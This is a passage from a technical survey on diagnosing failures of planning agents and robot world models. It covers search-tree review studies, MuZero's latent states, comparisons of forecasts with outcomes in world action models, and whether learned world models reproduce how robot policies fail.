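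Seven graduate students tried the method in two-hour sessions that began with a half-hour tutorial. All had taken a course in reinforcement learning, but none had seen the agent before. They wrote 126 rules, of which the researchers judged 98 to be sound and 16 to be wrong. The other 12 described things that usually hold, so a violation would be worth checking. About two-thirds of the 110 rules that were not wrong went beyond the examples the students had received. One student wrote that a player whose top base has no health left should have no chance of winning in the top lane, and the agent broke that rule.

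*Beyond Value* reports that the students found both known and previously unknown flaws, but it gives a count only for the rules they wrote. The number of distinct flaws is probably well below 110. One student wrote 41 of the usable rules, and many of those checked that a number stayed within its allowed range.

Finding an error in an agent's plan does not by itself explain a defeat. This agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against opponents that did not plan, even though, in the one game examined, a quarter of its predicted transitions broke a basic rule about the enemy's top base. Many of those errors may have had no effect on its choices. To show that one of them caused a loss, someone would have to correct the prediction, run the search again and see whether the agent chose a different purchase. An engineer could do this with the delivery robot's map, but neither Tug-of-War study reports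 doing it.

### Hiding the tree from some of the participants

Neither of those studies had a control group. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) came closer to a comparison in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. They recruited 22 people who knew strategy games but had not studied AI, and showed them all the same planner playing the same game. One group could explore the planner's search tree, while the other saw only the available purchases and a score for each, which an agent could provide by scoring actions without predicting their results.

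The group with the tree made 48 remarks based on what they had seen of the agent's reasoning, and the group without it made 20. Nine of the 48 and four of the 20 were bug reports. All four reports from the group without the tree questioned the agent's strategy, such as why it had left money unspent near the end. People with the tree could also name a false prediction, such as the wrong number of marines. Similarly, in the delivery robot example, only the planner's log lets a reader tell a bad prediction from a bad choice. But the study was too small for a statistical comparison. The researchers also did not measure whether the remarks were accurate, and they counted expressions of confusion as bug reports.

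Reading the tree can also create false confidence. In an earlier stage of the research with 11 students, several felt sure they had recognized the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two rounds ahead.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) measured how many errors people miss. In the study, 65 gamers with no AI training saw part of the tree at two decisions. The parts they saw contained ten known errors, half in the transition model and half in the value function. The errors had arisen naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in trial runs rarely noticed them. About half the participants followed a structured review based on US Army debriefings. They answered set questions about what the agent had done, why, and what it should change, and had to finish each row of the tree before moving to the next.

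On average, people using the structured review found 23 percent of the errors, and the others found 8 percent. Only 18 percent of the review group's reports matched a known error, compared with 12 percent for the others. Everyone had the same tree, so the difference came from the procedure. The two-hour limit on sessions probably lowered both groups' scores. But the researchers had already cut the tree down to a portion that contained all ten errors, which a real investigator would have to find first.

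### Planners that search over latent states

Rules about base health require a number that represents base health. *Beyond Value* therefore excludes agents that search over latent states, and gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's program for playing Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. This exclusion is a serious objection to treating the Tug-of-War results as evidence about planners in general.

MuZero has three learned functions. The first encodes an observation as a latent state. The second predicts the next latent state and the reward from a latent state and an action. The third estimates a latent state's value and assigns a probability to each possible action. In training, MuZero runs its model through several steps of actions from recorded play. It adjusts the three functions jointly so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match the rewards that followed plus an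 estimate of those still to come, and the action probabilities match the results of its own search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this training does not require a latent state to reproduce an observation.

The theory behind this is called *value equivalence*. In the version that *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) applies to MuZero, a model is equivalent to the real environment for a set of policies Π if

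V̂^π(s) = V^π(s) for every state *s* and every policy π in Π,

where V^π(s) is the return that policy π can really expect from state *s*, and V̂^π(s) is the return it can expect in the model. The equation does not require the model's states to resemble real ones.

Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two equally fast lifts that open onto the same lobby, and its model predicts that it will enter the left lift and come out of the right one. This is impossible, but the model still gives the correct return for every policy that acts the same way after either lift, so the error doesn't affect the choice among those policies. If the states were legible, people could use a rule against switching lifts to find the error, even though it does no harm. In MuZero, nobody could write that rule, because no number in the latent state is known to represent a lift.

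MuZero's models do not fully achieve value equivalence either. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards the agent would actually have received. The more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data, the worse the model predicted its results. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem by favouring actions that the agent's policy already makes likely, for which the model is more accurate. The model is therefore least reliable when an investigator uses it to find out what would have happened if the agent had done something unusual.

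Some checks do not require a readable state. An investigator can compare predicted rewards and values, which are ordinary numbers, with what happened. Symmetry tests can also work. For example, one could mirror a Go position and check that MuZero's estimated value stays the same. But engineers could run a similar test on a reactive policy by mirroring a camera image and checking whether the steering command reverses. A planner that supports only such checks has therefore lost much of its diagnostic advantage over a reactive policy.

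### What researchers have decoded from MuZero

Researchers have tried to make MuZero's latent states readable. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) presents a tool for plotting them with principal component analysis, a method that reduces a long list of numbers to the few combinations that vary most. The researchers also tried adding terms to the training objective to give the latent states a clearer structure. Such a plot can show which situations the model represents similarly, but an investigator could not use it to check a rule about base health.

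In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero to reconstruct observations from its latent states and to keep those states consistent over time. They found that the model learned better latent states for two board games, Gomoku and 9-by-9 Go, than for three Atari games. With a reconstructed board, an investigator could in principle check a predicted position against the rules of Go. But the added training tasks change the agent, so these results don't show that the latent states of an ordinary MuZero contain the same information.

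Guei and colleagues also found that MuZero's planning can correct for inaccuracies in its model, so a false position in the search tree doesn't prove that the chosen move was wrong. The same difficulty arose with the Tug-of-War agent, which made many impossible predictions, so decoding MuZero's states would not remove it.

### Explanations for planners and for reactive agents

Pictures decoded from a latent model can help non-experts diagnose failures. Singh and colleagues tested their backwards-running model on 70 people, who watched Dreamer agents fail to make coffee in a simple game resembling Minecraft. The researchers had moved, removed or blocked an object in each scene, and participants had to choose the right object and change from 16 combinations. People who saw only a video and snapshots answered correctly 27 percent of the time. Those who also saw generated pictures of what the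 agent expected answered correctly 65 percent of the time and took no longer.

The test suited the pictures well because the cause was always a change in the surroundings, which people could find by comparing the expected scene with the real one. The researchers had also deliberately trained the agents to depend on a fixed layout. If the agent had failed because its model predicted the effects of actions badly, the pictures might have helped less or even misled people. Dreamer also doesn't plan ahead when it acts, so the pictures explained its choices afterwards rather than recording how it made them.

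Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, found a similar improvement with a reactive agent. They trained one agent to play the Atari game Space Invaders normally and made another blind to its own ship. Their tool slightly altered an image from the game so that the agent would choose a different action. After watching videos of both agents, 17 of 30 people picked out the flawed one, and none could name the flaw. After seeing the altered images, 27 picked the flawed agent and 18 named the flaw. A second group of 30 was instead shown real game images, the most similar ones that led to a different action, and the number who picked the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14. The fall could be due to chance, but the real images did not help, and many participants found them confusing.

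These scores can't show which kind of agent is easier to diagnose, because the games, faults and questions all differed. *ASQ-IT* (2023), which includes a fault-finding study with 13 participants, also compares two explanation tools rather than two kinds of agent. None of these studies gives one group a planner and another a reactive agent trained for the same task, then compares how well the groups find the faults. Dodge and colleagues hid part of one planner's tree because training two separate agents to choose the same actions would have been extremely difficult. But this does not reproduce what an investigator could do with a real reactive agent. A fairer test would plant comparable faults in both agents and let each group use the best tools for its agent, including altered images and activation probes for the reactive one.

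## Whether comparing forecast and outcome locates the fault

The people who read the Tug-of-War trees had to find mistakes by thinking about the game. After a real failure, an investigator also knows what happened and can compare it with the agent's forecast, provided the agent saved its forecast at each decision. The investigator then sorts failures by whether the outcome matched the forecast and whether the forecast showed the task succeeding.

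| | Forecast showed success | Forecast showed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome matched | The task failed after the forecast ended, or in a way the forecast left out | The agent chose badly, misread the scene or the task, or had no good option |
| Outcome differed | Perception, prediction or execution went wrong | Perception, prediction or execution went wrong, and the choice of action is suspect too |

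Suppose the delivery robot's planner forecasts that the robot will reach the office in 40 seconds, but it stops at the barrier. The forecast alone can't show whether the sensors, the map or the prediction was at fault, although the rest of the planner's log often can.

If the planner forecast the stop and drove in anyway, the first thing to check is how it scores routes, though both routes may have been blocked, so that every option led to failure. A perception error can also produce a matching forecast. Suppose the robot misreads a door sign, forecasts that it will arrive at room 12 and arrives there, when the parcel was for room 21. Anyone who knows the address can see that the forecast outcome is a failure, but nothing in the robot's model marks it as one.

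A task can also fail after a forecast of success has come true. Many robot policies forecast only a second or two ahead, so a robot can make normal progress through dozens of accurate forecasts before the task fails.

### Robots that carry out the wrong video

NVIDIA's DreamZero is a world action model built on a 14-billion-parameter video generator. It produces 1.6 seconds of video and movement at a time. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, tested it on a two-armed robot in places and with objects absent from its training data. On familiar kinds of task, it made 62 percent of the possible progress on average, compared with 27 percent for the best VLA policy. They attribute most of its failures to errors in the generated video rather than in turning the video into movement, because the robot did what the video showed.

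Ye and colleagues give no count, but they describe two failures. In one, the robot was told to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. DreamZero generated a video of the robot passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the robot did that. In the other, the robot should have opened an oven before picking up some bread. The video showed it picking up the bread first, and the robot got stuck at the oven with the bread in its gripper.

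In both cases, the video accurately predicted what the robot would do, but it was a bad plan because it showed the task going wrong. This is a different kind of error from a planner's forecast that the robot will pass through a barrier, where the prediction itself is wrong.

An investigator could not normally make this comparison from DreamZero's records. After each set of movements, the software discards the predicted video and continues from the real camera images. This stops prediction errors from building up, but the investigator would have to add a step to save the forecasts. A faster version of DreamZero learns to choose movements while the video is still mostly noise, so it may leave only a rough forecast to save.

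### Forecasts in clean and randomized scenes

Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed use of the method so far in *GreenWAM*. They adapted a world action model, also called GreenWAM, to 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking blocks. The policy learned each task from 50 demonstrations in clean scenes. They then tested it in similar clean scenes and in randomized ones with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights.

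The policy forecasts about one second of video, carries out the corresponding movements, and then forecasts again. Sidorov and colleagues compared each forecast of the head camera's view with what the camera recorded. They measured the difference with LPIPS, an image distance calculated from features that an image-recognition network extracts. It is zero for identical images and grows as they look less alike. They averaged the distance over each attempt, grouped the attempts by that average, and reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures from each kind of scene.

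| | Clean scenes | Randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the full benchmark | 87 percent | 48 percent |
| Success by accuracy of forecasts | 86 to 96 percent, except in the 6 percent of attempts with the worst forecasts | 85 percent with the most accurate forecasts, 27 percent with the least accurate |
| Review of 20 failures | 19 had correct forecasts, including of the bad result | 13 came from how the policy saw the scene |

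In the clean scenes, the policy correctly forecast that it would fail to release a block, stack blocks in the wrong order or drop an object beside its target. Sidorov and colleagues conclude that it predicted the effects of its actions correctly but chose the wrong actions. In the randomized scenes, 13 failures occurred either because the forecast did not match what happened or because the policy grasped the wrong object, as it had forecast.

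In that second group, as with the delivery robot at the wrong door, the policy misread the scene and its forecast came true. Sidorov and colleagues don't say how many of the 13 belong to this group, so the number of randomized failures with a wrong forecast could be well below 13.

### What the image distance can miss

About a third of the randomized attempts were in the group with the worst forecasts. If the success rate in this run was close to the 48 percent on the full benchmark, that group contained a little under half of all the randomized failures. So failure was more likely when the forecast was very inaccurate, but most failures occurred in attempts with better forecasts.

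Failure could also cause poor forecasts. A robot that drops something ends up in situations its demonstrations never covered, which may make its forecasts worse. To check this, Sidorov and colleagues examined only the first 100 steps of each randomized attempt. Attempts with accurate early forecasts still succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones, so failure is unlikely to explain the whole link. However, a strange background could make the video harder to generate and, separately, make the target harder to find. Tasks that are hard to perform may also be hard to forecast, and the groups being compared mix attempts from all 50 tasks.

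Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence. Changing only the background lowered success by 12 points, even though the physical task stayed the same. This fits the view that the policy misreads unfamiliar scenes. Training on demonstrations with altered backgrounds then raised success in randomized scenes by 13 points on a selected set of tasks, without changing success in clean scenes. But adding only clutter lowered success by less than a point, so grasping the wrong object may be a small part of the problem, or may happen mainly when other things change too.

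Sidorov and colleagues also trained the policy with a small share of examples in which it only predicted video and did not choose movements. Including these examples raised success in randomized scenes by 8 points and made no clear difference in clean ones. This result would be expected if poor prediction or perception limits success only in unfamiliar scenes. But the comparison used one training run of each kind, and the extra examples could have helped the policy perceive the scene without improving its forecasts.

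Image distance can also miss small differences that decide the outcome. When the researchers replayed expert movements with random joint errors of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), 80 percent of attempts succeeded. With errors of 0.1 radians, only 30 percent did. An arm that is a few degrees off occupies almost the same part of the image, so a forecast can look right but wrongly predict whether the gripper will close on the object.

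In some of the clean failures, a correct forecast shows little foresight. If a gripper is holding a block and not moving, repeating the last image would predict the scene a second later about as well. In successful clean attempts, GreenWAM's forecasts typically had about a ninth of the squared error of repeating the last image. A fairer test of foresight would make the same comparison for the failures, at the moment when the robot made its mistake.

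### One kind of failure, two explanations

Sidorov and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and DreamZero's to the test conditions. Ye and colleagues always tested DreamZero in unfamiliar surroundings, where GreenWAM's forecasts also go wrong. In familiar scenes, GreenWAM forecasts correctly and the fault lies in its actions. The conditions probably matter, because GreenWAM's results differ so much between the two kinds of scene.

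But this does not explain DreamZero's two published failures. Its videos of the marker and the bread matched what the robot did, as GreenWAM's forecasts did in 19 of 20 clean failures. The same records support two explanations. Ye and colleagues blame the video because it showed the wrong plan and the robot followed it. Sidorov and colleagues would presumably blame the action because the video correctly showed where the wrong action led.

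The disagreement is about whether the bad video caused the bad action or the other way round. The answer depends on whether the system determines the future or the action first. DreamZero generates both in a single network. GreenWAM's policy has separate weights for video and action, but they exchange information at every layer. In either system, a match between forecast and outcome can't show which came first. To find out, an investigator would have to alter the video inside the network and see whether the action changed.

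Because the policy produces the video and the action together, a match is also weaker evidence that it interpreted the scene correctly. The two can agree and both be wrong if they are based on the same error. For example, a policy that mistakes a red cup for the red block it should pick up may reach for the cup and also forecast a hand closing on the cup.

The review is also small. With 19 of 20 clean failures forecast correctly, the true share is probably between 75 and 100 percent, so it is fairly secure that most of this policy's clean failures are forecast correctly. Of the 20 randomized failures, 13 were attributed to misreading the scene, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 41 to 85 percent, so the sample is too small to establish that most had that cause. Sidorov and colleagues judged their own system, and they do not report using a second reviewer or hiding which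 scenes were randomized. A reviewer who expects unfamiliar scenes to confuse the policy might describe an ambiguous grasp as a perception error in a randomized scene and as a bad choice in a clean one.

### Testing the video and the movements separately

A fault is easier to locate when one network makes the video and another turns it into movement. *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on 21 simulated tasks. People rated 210 of its videos, anonymized and shuffled, and judged that 68 percent were physically plausible, followed the instruction and showed the task completed. A simulated robot carrying out movements decoded from the system's videos succeeded in only 46 percent of trials.

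The ratings and the trials used different videos, so they can't be combined to count the failures in each cell of the table. But the gap suggests that the robot often failed after a forecast of success. In those cases, the fault could lie in the video, the decoder or the robot's ability to follow the commands.

Several changes to the system help separate these possibilities. On three tasks, the original system succeeded 53 percent of the time. Smoothing abrupt changes in the decoded commands made little difference, with success at 52 percent. Generating four videos and using the one with the smoothest, most feasible commands raised success to 63 percent, and retraining the video generator while keeping the decoder fixed raised it to 65 percent. The retrained generator also did better with a different decoder that wasn't used in its training. These results suggest that the video was an important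 source of the failures, but they don't rule out faults in the decoder.

Judging by eye whether a forecast "showed success" can be unreliable. A video can look convincing and still imply a jump in the arm's position that no robot could follow. Across all 21 tasks, retraining raised the share of videos that people approved from 68 to 84 percent, but the robot's success rate rose only from 46 to 52 percent.

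### A value estimate that ignores the forecast

GreenWAM's clean failures suggest that a policy can generate a correct picture of a bad result without acting on it. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, tested more directly whether forecasts contain information that could improve the policy's choice of movement. They saved a simulator's complete state at a decision, tried several movements from that state, and let the policy finish the task several times after each one to get a success rate for each movement. They ran more than 100,000 such branches with four world action models.

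Two of the models, Cosmos Policy and Streaming-WAM, can generate the future that would follow a given movement. Gao and colleagues trained simple probes to rank the candidates from the model's internal representation of that future. They also tested Cosmos Policy's *value head*, the part of the network that estimates the robot's chance of success. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the real success rates in simulated kitchen tasks, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

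| What ranked the candidates | Average rank correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Probe of the forecast future | 0.19 |
| Same kind of probe, given the real future | 0.15 |
| Cosmos Policy's value head | 0.01 |

The forecasts were about as informative as the real images, but the value head made almost no use of them. However, given one situation that led to success and one that led to failure, it scored the successful one higher 90 percent of the time. It had learned in training to tell good situations from bad ones, and the differences between actions in the same situation are much smaller. A probe of the numbers just before the value head's final calculation reached 0.11, so that last step lost some of the useful information.

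For the delivery robot, this would be a planner that forecasts one blocked corridor and one clear one, then gives them nearly the same score. Comparing the forecast with the outcome would show that the planner correctly predicted the failure. The extra tests would also show that the information was lost in the scoring.

The forecasts were still only weakly informative, with a correlation of 0.19. In one task, turning on a stove, moving the robot's hand by 2 centimetres reliably changed its chance of success, but neither the forecast nor the real images up to 32 steps later showed which shifts would help. The difference appeared only later in the attempt, after the period a short forecast covers.

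### When another action would only have been luckier

To say that an agent chose badly, an investigator needs to know that another action would have done better. Replaying each alternative once can't establish that, because later steps involve chance. Suppose an agent has 16 candidate actions and each leads to success half the time. If the chosen one fails, about half of the others will succeed when replayed once, so the agent will appear to have made a mistake even though all 16 were equally good.

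Gao and colleagues measured this effect. Let Y_cj be 1 if candidate *c* succeeds on repeat *j*, and 0 if it fails. The usual estimate of what a better choice could gain is

average over *j* of (max_c Y_cj − mean_c Y_cj).

In the example with 16 equal candidates, the apparent gain is almost 0.5, or 50 points, when the true gain is zero. Plans that a planner picks for their high estimates tend to fall short of those estimates for the same reason. Picking the best candidate using some of the repeats and scoring it on a different one corrects this.

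With 16 movements that Cosmos Policy itself generated, the usual estimate showed a gain of 10 points. When the researchers picked a candidate from three repeats and scored it on a fourth, about 1 point remained. Three repeats can miss some real differences, and in a larger test on other tasks, between a quarter and two thirds of the apparent gain was real for three of the models. Even so, chance explained much of what looked like poor choice. The generated movements were also nearly identical, with final hand positions typically a few millimetres apart, so the policy had little to choose from.

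Shifting the hand by up to 10 centimetres created alternatives that were better in some situations, mainly where the policy's own movement tended to fail. Gao and colleagues trained a selector that first predicts whether Cosmos Policy is about to fail and, if so, picks a shifted movement. The selector raised success from 76.9 to 81.6 percent on familiar tasks. A version trained without the test tasks raised success from 62.6 to 69.8 percent on unfamiliar ones. Both reduced total failures by about a fifth without changing the underlying model.

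The agent could have avoided those failures by choosing differently, but it may not have needed the forecast to do so. On familiar tasks, a version of the selector that ranked shifts using only the current situation and each shift's direction gained 1.9 points per decision, nearly as much as the full version's 2.5.

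## Whether a learned world model reproduces how a policy fails

A reactive policy makes no forecast to compare with the outcome, but an investigator can run it inside a separate world model and watch how it fails. For the delivery robot, the investigator would start with a saved image of the corridor. The policy turns the image into wheel speeds, the world model generates the next image from those speeds, and the policy acts on the generated image. Researchers call this a closed loop because each prediction influences the next action. The investigator can then move the simulated barrier and try again without having to retrieve the real robot.

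*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLA policy in such a loop. The policy outputs a chunk of movements, the world model generates the matching frames, and these steps repeat until the attempt ends. Another network then classifies the video as a success or failure.

In an open loop, the investigator feeds the model a recorded series of actions without running the policy. This tests only whether the model predicts the results of those actions. A closed loop is harder because the policy acts on the model's images, so a small mistake in one image can change the policy's next action and make the generated run drift away from the real one.

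The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) uses the term *outcome preservation* for the basic requirement that a generated run should succeed or fail as the real one would. Diagnosis also requires the policy to fail in the same way in both runs.

### Dropping the cloth or grasping the basket

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests the stricter requirement that a world model reproduce how a policy fails, not just whether it fails. In one example, a robot has to put a cloth in a basket. In the reference run, the robot picks up the cloth and drops it. In the world model, the same policy starts from the same image but tries to grasp the basket. Both runs fail, so they would agree if only their outcomes were compared. But an engineer who saw only the world model's run would try to fix how the policy chooses its target, which would not stop the robot from dropping the cloth.

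The main experiment covered seven world models, five policies and 20 tasks for a two-armed robot in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator that stood in for reality. Each policy attempted each task 50 times. The researchers also tested six of the models in a second simulator, LIBERO, and on a real humanoid robot, the G1. They first trained every world model further on expert demonstrations from the platform it would be tested on.

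Experts labelled each failure as one of planning (the wrong target, step or order) or execution (the right step, done badly). The labels describe visible behaviour. A reactive policy may have no separate planning component, so even a correct label would not show what went wrong inside the network.

Suppose a policy fails 10 percent of attempts through planning and 30 percent through execution, but in the world model it fails 30 percent through planning and 10 percent through execution. The success rate is 60 percent in both cases, but each failure rate is off by 20 percentage points, and an engineer would start with the wrong problem. In RoboTwin, the average error of this kind ranged from 15.9 points for the best world model to 33.5 for the worst. Running the same policies again in the simulator gave a difference of 6.1 points, so chance explains little of the error. But this measure also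 rises when a model gets the total number of failures wrong, so not all of the error comes from confusing the two types.

The table also shows how well each world model tracked differences between the five policies, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Where the policies ran again | Error in failure-type rates (points) | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure rates at each stage |
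|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin itself | 6.1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 15.9 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Ctrl-World | 17.1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 18.4 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| A2World | 21.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| DreamDojo | 22.4 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| BWM | 23.6 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 33.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

DW05 was moderately useful for judging which policies succeed more often, but it gave almost no information about which ones fail at which stage of a task. When sorting blocks by size in the simulator, one policy failed 66 percent of its attempts while grasping the smallest block and 16 percent while placing a block. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 percent, and the main failure moved from grasping to placing for all five policies. BWM came close to the simulator in this case, with 66 and 10 percent, but its correlation with the simulator on failure stages was close to zero across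 all the tasks. A close match on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will reproduce the correct failure stage on another.

### Where success turns into failure

An investigator may also want to know how far an object can move before a policy stops working. In RoboTwin, Zhang and colleagues moved, rotated or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured each difference again with new runs.

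In one pair, rotating a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 percent to 0. Four world models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. Across all 60 pairs, 95.2 percent of the models' responses understated the size of the change.

That figure partly reflects the researchers' choice of pairs with large changes, since a model can't overstate a fall from 100 percent to 0. The size of the errors is more informative. The predicted change in success was wrong by 46 to 72 percentage points on average, depending on the model and on what changed, compared with 2 points or less when the simulator repeated its own test. Even the best model for each kind of change got the direction right only 59 to 76 percent of the time. An engineer relying on these models could conclude that a policy copes with a rotated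 bottle when it always fails.

In LIBERO, the models were often too pessimistic and predicted failure almost everywhere. When a book was turned from 40 to 50 degrees, the real success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent, but three models predicted 0 percent at both angles. In another LIBERO task, three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18 to 36 percent of attempts, but DreamDojo predicted failure in 98 to 100 percent. An investigator therefore can't correct for the models' optimism elsewhere by assuming that the real policy is always somewhat worse than the model predicts.

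### How a model can fit its data without using the action

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a cause they call failure insensitivity, in which a model's predictions barely differ between an action that succeeds and one that fails from the same starting point.

Researchers tested Cosmos Policy's value head by altering successful demonstrations and executing the altered versions in LIBERO to find out which failed. The released model gave 79 percent of the verified failures a value above 0.5. On average, it rated the failing actions 0.601 and the successful ones 0.603.

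The training data allow this. Demonstrations usually contain one action for each situation, so a model can often predict what comes next from the situation alone. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the action *a* = π(*x*) in situation *x*. For any predictor *f*(*x*, *a*), one can define another that does not use the action as an input:

*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*))

On every recorded example, *h* and *f* give the same answer, so they have the same training error. A model trained only on the delivery robot's slow corners, for example, could learn that a corner leads to a safe turn, whatever the wheel speeds. The proof shows that a model can fit the data this way, but it doesn't show that trained networks do. It also covers only a simplified predictor of success or failure, while real models generate video.

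Experiments in *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fit the explanation. After further training on successful demonstrations from one robot, a version of DreamDojo showed 92 percent of normal commands completing the task, up from 14 percent. But it correctly showed failure for only 23.1 percent of commands altered so that they should fail, down from 48.7 percent. A model seven times larger correctly showed failure for 12.8 percent of the altered commands, both before and after the extra training.

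Insensitivity could also explain the pessimistic results in LIBERO, since a model that always predicts failure distinguishes actions no better than one that always predicts success. But the bottle and book tests changed the scene, while Xu and colleagues changed the action, so weak responses to the two kinds of change may have different causes.

### Training on altered actions that really failed

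To repair the models, Xu and colleagues take a successful demonstration and change it from a chosen moment onwards, for instance by loosening the grip, releasing too early or tilting the wrist. They make each change at several levels of severity and execute every version. They then train the models on the failures, the altered versions that still succeeded and the original data. This training data includes different actions from the same starting point, with different results.

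The researchers tested this method on a physical arm moving a cup and compared it with further training on successful demonstrations alone. Two evaluations each used 15 failing action sequences from demonstrations left out of training. A prediction counted as success-like if a neural network's representation of its final image was closer to that of a recorded success than to that of the recorded failure. Success-like predictions fell from 27 of 30 with successful demonstrations alone to 10 of 30 with this method.

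This measure probably exaggerates how often the predictions look successful. In the first evaluation, three people rated videos without knowing which model had produced them. They saw success in none of the repaired model's 15 predictions, while the automatic measure counted six. For the model before repair, they counted eight and the automatic measure counted 13. Both methods show that the repair helped, but they give different estimates of how serious the problem was.

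A model that predicts success less often may have become more pessimistic rather than more accurate. On the set of LIBERO tasks used for the repair, the share of failures rated above 0.5 fell from 80 percent to an average of 38 percent over four training runs. In the main run, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.74, so the model got better at telling successes from failures. However, it also predicted failure for 38 percent of successful sequences, up from 31 percent. On a different set of longer tasks, the repaired model rated only 2.5 percent of failures above 0.5, but it predicted failure for 99 percent of the successes too.

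The kind of failure in the training data also seems to matter. With equal numbers of failures, the altered demonstrations produced a difference of 0.124 between the average values of successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for failures from ordinary runs of a policy. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the shared starting point may not be the only reason for the larger difference. Repairing the model on the cup task did not clearly help it predict failures with a cube. The researchers did not test whether repaired models rank policies better.

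### Movements the demonstrators never made

A failing policy often moves in ways that no demonstrator did. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models follow such movements. Their benchmark, WorldEcho, contains 1,750 action sequences that they also executed in RoboTwin. Some sequences repeated demonstrations. Others were demonstrations with small changes, demonstrations moved to a different starting scene, actions chosen by learned policies, or arbitrary movements within the robot's range.

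All six models trained only on demonstrations did worse on the unfamiliar sequences. Sometimes the picture broke down, which an investigator would notice. At other times, the arm moved smoothly and plausibly but did not follow the command. A combined measure of position and rotation error rose by the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 centimetres, which could turn a missed grasp into a successful one. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the error in all six models.

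WorldEcho measures whether the robot's hand goes to the right place, but a model can predict the hand's position correctly and still be wrong about what happens to the object. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded actions in an open loop and compared the results with video of the real attempts, about 40 percent of which had failed. In one case, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the model showed it lifting the fruit. On one robot, over complete episodes of about two minutes, the best model scored 73 out of 100 for the positions of the arm and objects but 60 for their physical results. Its score for physical results was 73 over the first 30 seconds alone, so the later part of a long replay is probably less reliable.

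Engineers can easily produce failures in a simulator, which also records exactly how each object moves. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, built a set of 62,000 simulated attempts by shifting or rotating successful grasps, or by changing when the gripper closed. Before training on these data, the best of five models predicted object motion only 10.4 percent more accurately than a method that copied the first frame, and two did worse than that method.

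Training one of the models on the simulated data, with extra weight on contact and surface motion, reduced its error in object motion by 28 percent. Its error in predicting how the results of two different actions would differ fell by 43 percent, but the original model had done worse on that test than the copying method, which predicts no difference. The trained model's error was about 31 percent lower than that of copying.

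The failure examples accounted for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison, training only on simulated successful holds reduced the average object error from 9.1 to 7.7 pixels. Replacing half of those examples with attempts in which the gripper closed without securing the object reduced it to 7.1. The failure examples improved predictions most for failed contacts, while training only on successful holds gave the best predictions for objects the robot was already holding. These tests covered short clips of fixed actions, and Zhao and colleagues leave closed-loop use to future work.

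### Ranking policies by success rate

Some studies report that world models rank policies very accurately. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares predicted and real success rates for six policies, each run in the same 90 sessions, and finds a correlation of 0.983. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.937 over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. Training on altered actions cut its average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, mainly because the earlier models had shown failed grasps as successful.

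These results are much better than the closed-loop correlations in *WorldFailBench*, which ranged from −0.31 to 0.60. One reason may be that both studies gave the model action sequences that the policies had already produced. A policy acting in a real scene reacts to what it sees, so if the arm goes back for a second attempt, its movements reveal that the first one failed. The model doesn't get this information in a closed loop.

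The comparisons also differ in difficulty. The 24 combinations in *DreamTrue* include easy and hard tasks, so a model could score well by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it ranked the policies incorrectly on every task. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task, and three of their five policies were the same one trained on different amounts of data. Rerunning the simulator still gave a correlation of 0.94, so the differences between the policies were large enough to measure.

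Replaying recorded actions can therefore work well for checking a world model, but it is of limited use for ranking a new policy, because someone has to run the policy first to record its actions. In a closed loop, none of the seven models ranked policies reliably enough to replace tests on a robot. They were even worse at showing which stage of a task fails or how much a change in the scene matters. For now, an investigator can use a closed-loop replay to look for possible failures and try to reproduce them on the robot, but a replay without failures is not evidence that the policy is safe.

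Anyone who wants to rely on a world model for more than this has to check it against real failures in the task at hand. On the G1 humanoid, A2World had a stage correlation of 0.47 when the robot swept up rubbish, the highest of the six models tested, but 0.05 when the robot collected clothes.

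## Whether the stated plan is what drives the action

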